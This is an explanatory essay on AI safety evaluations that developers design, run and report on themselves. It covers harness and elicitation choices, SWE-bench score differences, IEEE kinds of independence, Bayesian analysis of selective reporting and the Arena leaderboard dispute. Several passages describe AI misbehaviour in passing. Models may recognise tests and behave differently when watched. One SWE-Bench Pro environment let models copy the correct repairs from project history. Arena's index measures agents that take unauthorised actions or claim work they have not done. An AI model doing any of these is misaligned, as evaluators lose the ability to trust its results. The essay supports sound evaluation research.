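# Safety tests built by AI developers and the independence of their evidence

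## Who makes each choice in a safety test, and what independence means

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, to help people decide whether the model is safe to release. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code. They answer questions in writing and can also act as agents, running commands on a computer, reading the output and continuing for many steps without a person's help. AI companies test whether these models can help with biological weapons or break into computer networks, whether they behave deceptively, and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. Government institutes and independent organisations also test some models. Usually, though, the company that made the model also built the test, ran it and reported the result, and it can sell the model sooner if the result is reassuring.

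The public learns about these tests mainly from system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of a model when they release it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, which announced a model in 2025, refers readers to the model's system card for details of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, the tests that inform its decisions about safeguards.

In a safety test, the model attempts tasks inside an evaluation environment, which consists of the tasks, the simulated world, the tools, the instructions and the scoring rules. The scoring rules turn the model's attempts into a score. The company compares the score with a limit and then writes a conclusion in the card, for instance that the model would not give serious help to people planning cyberattacks. This is a rule-out claim, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, inferred from its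 failure on tests. The score comes from a few dozen exercises in one week, but the claim covers everyone who will ever use the model. Whoever designed the environment determined how well the score supports the claim.

### One cyberattack test, choice by choice

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could give serious help to someone who attacks a hospital's computer network. The company would face choices that arise in real tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of testing practice by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, discusses most of them.

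The company starts with a threat model, a description of who does the harm, with what skills and by what route. The attacker might be a teenage beginner or an experienced criminal gang. A model that can't teach the gang anything might still help the teenager through the whole attack. If the attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and the AI Security Institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such users.

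The company next chooses the tasks. Suppose it writes 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a short piece of text hidden on a target machine and can reach it only by breaking in. The Institute uses this format extensively, partly because a computer can score it. The company also has to decide which skills the exercises test. The Institute found that performance varies greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a poor score on attacking websites is weak evidence about cracking passwords. If all 40 exercises involve attacking websites, the test measures only part of what the word "cyberattack" covers.

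The target network can be more or less like a hospital's. It may have three machines or three hundred, and it may or may not have a defender who watches for intruders and shuts them out. The exercises are easier without a defender. If the test leaves out the staff, the model can't trick them into giving away a password, as a real attacker could. Nobody can run the test on a working hospital, so it has to use a substitute, and somebody has to show, with help from people who know the field, that success on the substitute correlates with the ability to do harm. The model may also recognise a crude imitation as a test and behave differently.

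The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs it through the test. A simple harness passes the model's commands to a terminal and returns the output. A more elaborate one adds hacking tools, a place to keep notes and a routine for recovering from mistakes.

Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model to show the most it can do. They reword instructions, try different settings, train the model a little further on similar exercises, or switch off its refusals. Switching off refusals matters because a model that declines to attack scores zero even if it could have succeeded. The AI Security Institute therefore wants companies to supply a version of the model that helps with whatever it is asked. The Institute admits that it is still far from being able to claim that it matches the most a well-motivated attacker would get from a model. Testers can also overestimate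 a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same exercises they later score.

Language models give different answers on different attempts, so a test's result depends on the number of runs and how they are counted. Suppose that of the 40 exercises the model always solves 10, never solves another 10, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 20 on any attempt. Its average score on a single attempt is (10 + 20 × 0.2) / 40, or 35%. If it gets ten attempts and one success is enough, its chance of solving each of those 20 exercises rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%, and its expected score rises to about 70%. A company that required success on all ten attempts would report 25%. The threat model should determine which figure to use. If an attacker can retry using little computing time, 70% is the relevant figure, but if the first failure sets off an alarm, 35% is more relevant.

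The company must also decide what counts as a solved exercise. If only finding the hidden text counts, a model that entered the network and took over two machines but ran out of time on the third scores zero. The Institute suggests giving partial credit for intermediate steps, which show how close a model is to completing the full attack. Testers often use a second language model to mark written answers, and someone then has to write its marking guide and compare its marks with those of human experts.

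Someone must also set the pass mark. In this test a low score favors the company, so passing means staying under a limit. If the limit is 50% and the model scores 35% under one counting method but 70% under another, the company may call it safe only under the first. The company could base the limit on what human experts score on the same exercises, or on the score of an older model that did no known harm. It could also choose the limit after seeing the result, which would make the test worthless as a check. The Institute aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold.

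The company's last choice is what to publish. It may publish the exercises, the prompts and every score, report in a single sentence that the model stayed below the threshold, or publish nothing. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a successful attack also shows readers how to carry it out.

A team acting in good faith, with a release date and a fixed budget, will make dozens of defensible decisions. If most of them favor a simpler harness and fewer attempts, the score will come out low.

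### One benchmark under many conditions

Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run, show most clearly how much such choices can change a score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a body of code and a description of a fault, changes the code, and automatic checks determine whether the repair works. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, selected the problems with the researchers who created the original SWE-bench. The selection was part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks, so a coding score had a place in safety decisions as well as in marketing. The top score on the *SWE-bench Verified* results page of Vals AI, a testing firm, was 97.0% in September 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI had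 already stopped using the benchmark because of flawed tests and contamination, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, but the record of how companies ran it is still useful.

Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools: a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and switched off the model's extended reasoning. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's score over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5. OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 tasks that, according to its *Introducing GPT-5*, it had validated on its own infrastructure. It averaged the results of an earlier model, o3-mini, over 4 trials. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over 10 trials. Many people put these scores side by side in charts, but the scores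 came from different tests with the same name.

The missing tasks make little difference to the scores. Epoch AI, a research group, ran 484 tasks and calculated in *SWE-bench Verified* that leaving out the other 16 would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 tasks. The model's score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all of the other 23 tasks, and about 76.1% if it had solved them all.

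The harness matters more. Scores on the same benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and limits on text length in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), provides better figures for several models on a harder successor to the benchmark. OpenAI had reported 54.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. CAIS got 50.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and 38.3% with a bare terminal. The gap was smaller for the full-sized GPT-5.4, which had a reported score of 57.7% and scored 50.5% with the bare terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's test, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 therefore leads Opus 4.6 by about four points on the companies' own figures, but trails it by about six when both use the bare terminal.

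A uniform harness may understate what a customer gets, because companies train their models to work well with particular tools and the harness may provide only a bare terminal. The SWE-bench team runs every model through one minimal harness to compare models with each other, and this is the right choice for that purpose. A test of dangerous capability is more informative with the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly obtain. A company has a strong reason to look for that harness when it wants to sell a coding model, but much less reason when a high score would delay the release. A difference of sixteen points, as with GPT-5.4-mini, could easily put a model on the other side of a pass mark.

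Readers can rarely reconstruct the conditions of a test afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one detail needed to re-run the test. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published results, the developers supplied none of the basic details and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported any results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

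### Building, running and interpreting

When a company announces that an outside group "tested" its model, the word can mean very different amounts of work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish between developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation. In the hospital example, developing the test includes choosing the threat model, the tasks, how realistic they are and the scoring rules. Conducting it includes choosing the harness, the elicitation and the number of attempts. Interpreting it means comparing the score with the pass mark and deciding what to tell the public.

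Thurnherr and colleagues give two reasons why the boundaries are not clean. First, someone who interprets a result may need to know a lot about how the test came about. A score of 35%, for example, means little to a reader who does not know that the network had no defender. Second, elicitation often has to be fitted to the particular model by trial and error, so the people who build that part of the test may need the same access to the model as the people who run it. As a result, an outsider who wants to design a demanding test of an unreleased model needs the company's cooperation from the start, although an outsider can write questions without access to the model.

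Setting a test's rules before it begins can provide some independence, even when the same people set the rules and run the test. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, baselines and scoring rules, and even drafts the report, before its staff begin work on the model, so nobody can quietly change the pass mark to suit the score. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on what the testers find.

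### Four kinds of independence

"Independent testing" may refer to the people, the test material, the relation between one test and another, or the freedom to publish. In practice, a test may be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

The tester's independence from the developer has the longest history, because builders of spacecraft and weapons had to deal with it long before anyone trained a language model. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defined this independence by three parameters in an annex to IEEE 1012, its standard for checking software (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2025).

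In the 2005 text, technical independence means that the testers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. They may share a tool with the developer if a separate one would cost too much, but they should first check that it does not hide errors. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the testing. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings to the programme's managers without the developer's prior approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the testing budget, so that nobody can divert the money when the findings become inconvenient.

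IEEE treats each of the three as a matter of degree. What it calls classical independence has all of them in full, and regulations generally demand it where a fault could cost lives. Further down comes the internal form, in which the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not work on the product. IEEE's worry about this form is more than loyalty or peer pressure. Colleagues tend to share the assumptions that hid the error in the first place. A safety team inside an AI company that tests the company's model is at best in this position. (IEEE's lowest form is called "embedded", which invites confusion, because an "embedded evaluator" in AI is an outsider with access close to an employee's.)

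The US Air Force told a National Academies committee studying the Space Shuttle's software that the farther a checking team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived (*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, 1993). The Air Force still thought independent checking was worth having, and so does NASA. Under *SWE-141*, a rule in its software handbook, NASA funds and manages the checking of its most important projects separately from the projects themselves. The Navy or NASA orders software as a customer and can hire one firm to write it and another to check it. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model, however, is its own customer, so if it does not pay for the checking, a government, a charity or a large buyer has to take on the customer's role.

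The second kind is the independence of the test from the training data. A test is independent in this sense if the model was not trained on its questions, its answers, or close variants of either. Training on such material is called contamination, and it can make a test measure memory instead of skill. The usual protection is a held-out test, which is kept from the developer and out of the training data. This kind of independence does not depend on the tester's character, so even a scrupulous outsider can get a wrong result from a contaminated test.

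The third is the independence of tests from one another. Suppose a hazard is present, test A misses it with probability *a*, and test B misses it with probability *b*. The tests are independent in this sense if the probability that both miss it is *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b are* both 20%, that is 4%. But if the misses all come from a common blind spot, a flaw that makes several tests miss the same hazard, the probability that both miss it stays at 20%, and the second test adds no protection.

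The fourth kind of independence is the freedom to publish without the developer's consent. A tester has it if the developer cannot stop, delay or reword the findings. The developer can still have a right to point out factual mistakes, or to ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, as long as the tester or a third party makes the final decision. IEEE covers part of this under managerial independence, but there the findings go to the programme's managers, while a safety claim about an AI model is addressed to the public. Without this independence, the public may see only the tests that went well and be unable to tell how many others there were.

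### Four hard cases

The table applies these definitions to four arrangements, with the ordinary in-house test at the top for comparison. The technical, managerial and financial columns describe the tester's independence from the developer. The rows for the two outsiders cover tests of a model already on sale, for which they need nobody's permission.

| Case | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Test from training data | Test from other tests | Publication |
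|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds and runs its own test | No | No | No | If the developer keeps it out | No | No |
| Outsider runs the developer's test | Little | Partly | If others pay | If the developer keeps it out | No | If the contract allows |
| Developer runs an outsider's test | In building only | In building only | In building only | Doubtful if the test is public | Mostly | No |
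| Two outsiders share one environment | Yes | Yes | If others pay | Doubtful if the environment is public | No | Yes |
| Government tester relies on the company for access | Yes | Partly | Yes | If the company keeps no logs | Yes | By agreement |

Suppose the company in the hospital example gives its 40 exercises and its harness to a security firm. The firm can usefully catch false reporting or a convenient choice of runs. But unless its contract lets it question the design, it will not notice that the threat model omits the gang or that the network lacks a defender, and rerunning the exercises with new staff will not fix those flaws. IEEE wants a technically independent tester to form its own understanding of the problem, whereas this firm has adopted the developer's.

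Public benchmarks usually reverse this arrangement, with outsiders choosing the tasks and the developer running them. Anthropic did not select the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so it could not have slanted them in its own favour, but it did choose which 489 of them to use, the tools and the number of trials. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it helped to build the benchmark and then reported its own models' results on it. Keeping such a test private helps only up to a point, because a developer that runs it on its own machines has seen the questions and also controls the next model's training data.

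CAIS found a fault in a shared environment, the ready-made package for SWE-Bench Pro. A model with free use of the terminal could look up the correct repair in the project's stored history or fetch it from the internet. CAIS closed these routes in its own copy and contributed the fixes, but warned that the official copies might remain open. Two groups with no ties to the developer or to each other could both use an unpatched copy and report the same inflated score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. In a dangerous-capability test, a shared fault could as easily lower scores. Every model would look harmless if someone set up the target machine wrongly and no attack could succeed.

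Sharing evaluation software is common, and for good reasons. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Epoch AI uses it. When a tool has thousands of users, they report its faults, and IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from special checks. IEEE adds that the important thing with such tools is to verify their inputs. In an AI test, those inputs are the tasks.

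The government tester is the hardest case to classify. The AI Security Institute has public money, its own staff and tests, and access to national security knowledge that no company has, so it comes near the classical form of independence. Yet to test a model properly before release, it says it wants the version without refusal training, the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further, regular talks with the company's engineers, and enough time. AI Security Institute staff also want guarantees that companies will not log the tests, since a log would show the company the questions. Where no law requires a company to grant these things, the company can shorten the testing window, hold back a version of the model or decline next time. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to be favourable.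 An institute that depends on repeat access has a weaker form of the same incentive, even if it is publicly funded.

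## How much a passed test proves when the developer chose it

How far a test result should change a reader's mind depends on how the result came about, and Bayes' rule puts a number on it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A reader who sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous is giving odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, that it is safe. After a test, the reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous:

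odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose 80% of models are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones (the figures are invented to show the arithmetic). Of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 720 of these pass, while 200 are dangerous and 40 of these pass. So 40 of the 760 models that pass are dangerous, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 5.3%. A safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. This is the likelihood ratio of a pass, and it raises the odds that a model is safe from 4:1 to 18:1.

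This assumes that the company fixed the test in advance and would have reported either result.

### Five tries, one announcement

Now suppose the company builds five versions of the test, with different tasks, harnesses or numbers of attempts, and announces a pass if the model passes any of them. Suppose also that the versions err independently. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, so it passes at least one with probability 67%. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the announced pass lowers the chance of danger only to 14.4%. The company could word its announcement exactly as it would after a single test.

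| Versions tried | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one | Chance of danger after an announced pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 19.8% |

If the company made twenty tries, its announcement of a pass is almost no evidence of safety. If it made five and published all the results, three passes and two failures would put the chance of danger at 14.9%, so "we found a pass among five tries" is about as strong evidence of safety as that mixed record. One pass and four failures would put the chance of danger at 99.6%, and a company that reports any pass would make the same announcement in that case.

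This can happen without anyone cheating. After an alarming score, a team will look for a fault in the test, often find a real one, fix it and run the test again, but it has less reason to look after a reassuring score. A pass loses less of its value as evidence if the five versions are similar, because a dangerous model that fails one will then tend to fail them all. If all five always gave the same result, the figure would return to 5.3%.

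Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a test a company tried. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the company tried five and would report any pass, and a 70% chance that it ran one fixed test. A dangerous model then produces an announced pass with probability 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 67%, or about 34%, and a safe one with probability 93%. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 8.4%. The pass should also slightly raise the reader's suspicion that the company tried five versions, from 30% to about 35%, because companies that do so announce passes more often.

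So even if a company ran only one fixed test, readers have reason to discount its pass, because another company in its place might have run several tests and reported only the one it passed. The pass counts in full only if the company gives readers a reason to rule out such selection, for instance by writing down its methods and scoring rules before the test, as the AI Security Institute does, or by publishing every run.

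### Results that hurt the company that reports them

A reported failure, unlike a pass, is stronger evidence if the reader suspects that the company chose among versions of the test. The fixed test fails 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a failure raises the chance of danger from 20% to 67%. If the company would have reported any pass among five versions, a reported failure means that all five failed. That happens to a third of dangerous models and one safe model in 100,000, so the chance of danger rises above 99.9%. For the reader with a 30% suspicion that the company does this, a failure raises the chance of danger to 70%, slightly more than the fixed test would.

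The figure of more than 99.9% is too high for any real case, because five versions built by one team may share a flaw that makes safe models fail. The direction of the effect is still right if the company wants a pass, but it might not. For example, a company selling a tool to security professionals may be glad to publish a frightening score on a hacking test, and readers should discount that score as they would otherwise discount a pass.

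### What silence tells

A company with a bad result can also publish nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why this shouldn't help it. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

One company's decision to publish its test results can give others a reason to publish theirs, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five companies have tested their models and know the risk of serious harm to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If none of them publishes, the public will assume the average, 30%, for each. The companies at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent companies is now 40%, which gives the company at 30% a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 45%, so the company at 40% publishes too. The last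 company can stay silent, but the public can still work out that its risk is 50%.

Unravelling would lead companies to report their AI test results without a law, but only under certain conditions. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, the market must know that the firm always has the information, and disclosure must cost nothing. The audience must also be able to verify what the firm discloses.

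AI companies rarely meet the condition about information, because outsiders don't know which tests they ran. In the 20% example, if a company publishes only passes and readers are sure that it ran the fixed test, they can treat silence as a failure, and the chance of danger is 67%. If they think there is only a 60% chance that it ran the test, silence could also mean that there was no test, and the chance of danger is 32%. Readers' uncertainty about whether the test was run therefore more than halves the danger they infer from the company's silence. Reuel and colleagues found published results so patchy that one more gap attracts little notice.

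Disclosure also requires staff to write up the results, and some details would help an attacker. A company can always cite that danger as its reason for saying little, and outsiders cannot easily tell when the danger is real.

A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants (Bond and Zeng, 2018). A high score on a hacking test could please customers and alarm regulators, so a cautious company might publish nothing even if the result would have pleased most readers. Bond and Zeng also cite evidence that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while those rated slightly lower do, to distinguish themselves from the ones below them. An undisclosed rating therefore doesn't prove that a restaurant is dirty.

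### A hazard that every test misses

Even if a company publishes everything and its model has passed every test, the results are less reassuring if the tests could all be wrong for the same reason. In the hospital example, a model that is good at tricking staff into revealing their passwords will pass any number of tests on networks with no staff.

Let safe models always pass, and let each test on its own miss 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, each further pass multiplies the odds by five. But suppose that half of that 20% comes from a common blind spot, so that 10% of dangerous models get past every test, and that only the remaining misses are independent. After *n* passes the likelihood ratio is

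1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ)

The second term in the bracket soon shrinks to nearly zero, but the 0.1 stays, so the ratio never exceeds 10, however many tests the model passes.

| Passes | Chance of danger, independent misses | Chance of danger, common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 2.4% |

With a blind spot of this size, the chance that a company's model is dangerous would stay at 2.4% even if the model passed a thousand more tests of the same sort. Passing one different sort of test, which also misses 20% of dangerous models but independently of the others, would lower the chance to 0.5%. The 10% can also represent a more general doubt, such as whether dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in all of them. A reader with that doubt should give little weight to the number of tests passed.

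Repeating one test can sometimes prove more than running two different ones, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, nobody is sure that the measuring instrument works. A working instrument always gives the true answer, and a broken one gives answers unrelated to the truth. Let *w* be the odds that a test suite works, and let *a* be the share of AI models that a broken suite passes. Two passes from the same suite have a likelihood ratio of 1 + *w*/*a*². Two passes from separate suites, whose chances of being broken are independent, have a ratio of (1 + *w*/*a*)².

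Suppose each suite has a 20% chance of working, so that *w* is 0.25, and a broken suite passes 20% of models. Two passes from the same suite have a ratio of 7.25, while passes from two different suites have a ratio of 5.06. A broken suite would pass a model twice only 4% of the time, so the second pass is good evidence that the suite works, which also makes the first pass stronger evidence. A different suite has its own 80% chance of being broken.

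Repeating one suite gives stronger evidence than using two different ones only when *w* + 2*a* is less than 1, which requires that a broken suite fail most models. A broken dangerous-capability test, such as one with a faulty target machine, tends to pass them. If broken suites pass 90% of models, the ratios are 1.3 for the repeated suite and 1.6 for the two different ones. The two different suites are better here, but both ratios are weak evidence. Checking that the suite works would help more, for example by having a human expert solve the exercises on the same machines.

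### Persuading a regulator without a lie

In the examples so far, the company either hid or overlooked something. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a party who chooses the test can gain even when it reports every result honestly and the audience knows exactly how the test works.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same numbers can be applied to a company and a regulator. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% sure the model is safe. The regulator would approve no models without a test, and the 30% that are safe with a perfect test.

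The company can win more approvals by choosing a test that passes every safe model and three sevenths of the dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models, all 300 safe ones pass, along with 300 of the 700 dangerous ones. Half of the models that pass are safe, which just meets the regulator's standard, so it approves all 600. The regulator knows that 70% of models are dangerous and that the company designed the test to win as many approvals as possible, but approving every model that passes is still its best choice by that standard.

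The test doesn't make the regulator right more often. With it, the regulator decides correctly on 700 of the 1,000 models, approving 300 safe ones and refusing 400 dangerous ones. It would also have been right 700 times if it had refused every model without looking at any test, so the company gets the whole benefit.

The design is clever because a failure is completely reliable and a pass is only just convincing enough. The company gains nothing from leaving the regulator 80% sure when 50% would do, so it makes the test easier until a pass barely persuades. In practice, no company knows its test's error rates well enough to aim for an error rate of three sevenths, but it doesn't have to, because each choice of a weaker harness or fewer attempts moves the test in that direction.

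A regulator that considers a wrongful approval much worse than a wrongful refusal will demand more confidence, so the company must offer a better test. If the regulator requires 90% confidence, the best test for the company passes all 300 safe models and only 33 dangerous ones. In general, the share of models approved is 30% divided by the required confidence. A stricter standard therefore removes most of the company's advantage, even if the company still designs the tests.

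Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends their model to reports that the sender may have influenced. In its example, the audience sees a central bank's report but doesn't know whether the country's leader dictated it.

Suppose the company in the regulator example has a 20% chance of being able to replace the test result with a pass. For a pass to remain persuasive, the company must design a stricter test that passes two sevenths of dangerous models instead of three sevenths. Including tampered results, 60% of models still get through. But if the chance of tampering exceeds three sevenths, or 43%, even a perfect test can't make the regulator 50% sure that a model is safe, so the regulator approves nothing. A company whose reports the public distrusts this much would gain from having somebody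 else report its results.

### Knowing how many results the company picked from

A selected result is less of a problem if the reader knows how the company selected it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) even found conditions under which a selected sample is more informative than a random one. They compare two evaluators who see the same small number of measurements. The first sees a random sample. The second sees the best measurements from a larger set, picked by a researcher with a stake in the result, and knows how large that set was.

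How much a selected score proves depends on how its random error is distributed. Suppose a safety score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five such scores is on average 11.6 points above the true value, so readers who don't know about the selection will be too optimistic by that amount on average. But the best of five has a standard deviation of only 6.7 points, because very high scores are rare. Readers who know that the company picked the best of five can therefore subtract 11.6 points and get a more precise estimate than a single random score would give.

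Selection makes the score weaker evidence when large upward errors are more common. With an exponential error, the best of five scores varies about 21% more than a single score. The Gumbel distribution falls between these cases, and with it selection only shifts the score upwards. The evaluator then subtracts the whole shift, so extra sampling is wasted effort and the researcher would gain by binding itself not to do any.

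These findings don't strengthen the evidence from the company that tried five pass-or-fail tests. A pass is the best possible result, so after enough tries almost every model has one, and a pass no longer distinguishes one model from another. The findings also don't make selecting a score better than disclosing all of them. In the normal case, a reader who saw all five scores could average them and would have an error of only 4.5 points. Di Tillio and colleagues do argue that an evaluator might tolerate some selection because the prospect of choosing encourages the researcher to collect more evidence.

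Not knowing the number of tries tends to hurt the evaluator, although even then a selected sample can sometimes be better than a random one. People may also fail to correct properly for the selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on a related model, found that participants playing researchers manipulated samples much as theory predicts, while those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the samples.

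### The Leaderboard Illusion

A public ranking of language models provides a real case of selection, with numbers. Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a positive strength and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at

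πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two strengths. On Arena's scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let companies enter several unreleased variants under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the variant they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each variant's maker by prompting the variant for that information. The counts also cover only January to March 2025, when Meta was preparing a launch.

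Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of choosing among variants by simulating a family of them with an average score of 1200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single entry, though a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In another simulation, a family of models that was weaker on average overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants, while the rival had only one entry.

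In a trial on the live site, two identical copies of a model, entered under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, and the margins overlapped in both pairs. The trial shows that luck can move a model several places, but with only one pair of each kind, it can't show how large the gain usually is.

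In its reply, Arena said the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It objected that the paper's original simulation had used an arbitrary spread of scores, so the predicted gain had nothing to do with Arena. It also pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter several variants if there was capacity. It added that a good benchmark should, among other things, help companies find their best model.

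Much of the gap between the 50-point and 11-point figures arises because the first includes real differences in quality between the simulated variants as well as luck, while the second counts only the gain that disappears with new votes, which must be luck. Eleven points is roughly what chance would give the best of 50 equally good models if each score had a typical error of five points. If the company releases the variant that won, its customers get the better model, and only the lucky part of the score misleads them. The case is different if the company releases another model. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

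Private testing also lets a company see more of what voters ask. In the trial by Singh and colleagues, testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much a company could gain on the live site.

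Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than rival models. Arena has since started selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business, which serves AI companies and others, reached an annualised revenue of $100 million within months of its launch in September 2025. In IEEE's terms, Arena has considerable technical independence but less financial independence than before.

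On September 18, 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before its release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark stays until enough new votes have come in. This addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck, as long as readers notice the label during launch week, when a score gets the most attention. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from its contests. To get an early score for a model about to be released, a company must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

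Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. But under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. Readers therefore can't tell whether a leading score is the best of two or the best of thirty, so they can't correct for the selection. It may also have become harder for outsiders to check the ranking. In an earlier version of the policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but in the 2026 version it promises "a fraction of the data".

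The same questions now apply to a safety ranking. On October 8, 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or claim to have finished work they haven't done. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the company announced new funding the same day at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in use. If developers can enter private variants in this ranking as they can in the others, they will be able to choose the one that looks best behaved, and readers will have to guess how many variants it was chosen from when judging how much its score proves.

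## Self-driving car disengagement reports: the tested company decides what counts as a failure

From 2014 to 2026, California made companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads report how often a person had taken over from the software. Companies had to report bad years too, so they could not test in private and publish only their best score, as companies can on Arena's leaderboard. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the figures, and the press used them to rank the companies. But each company decided which events to count, and its rank depended heavily on that decision.

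### What companies had to count

A test car usually carried a safety driver, an employee who sat at the wheel and watched the road. The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode that followed the detection of a "failure" in the technology, or that happened because safe driving "requires" the driver to take over at once. In a car without a driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

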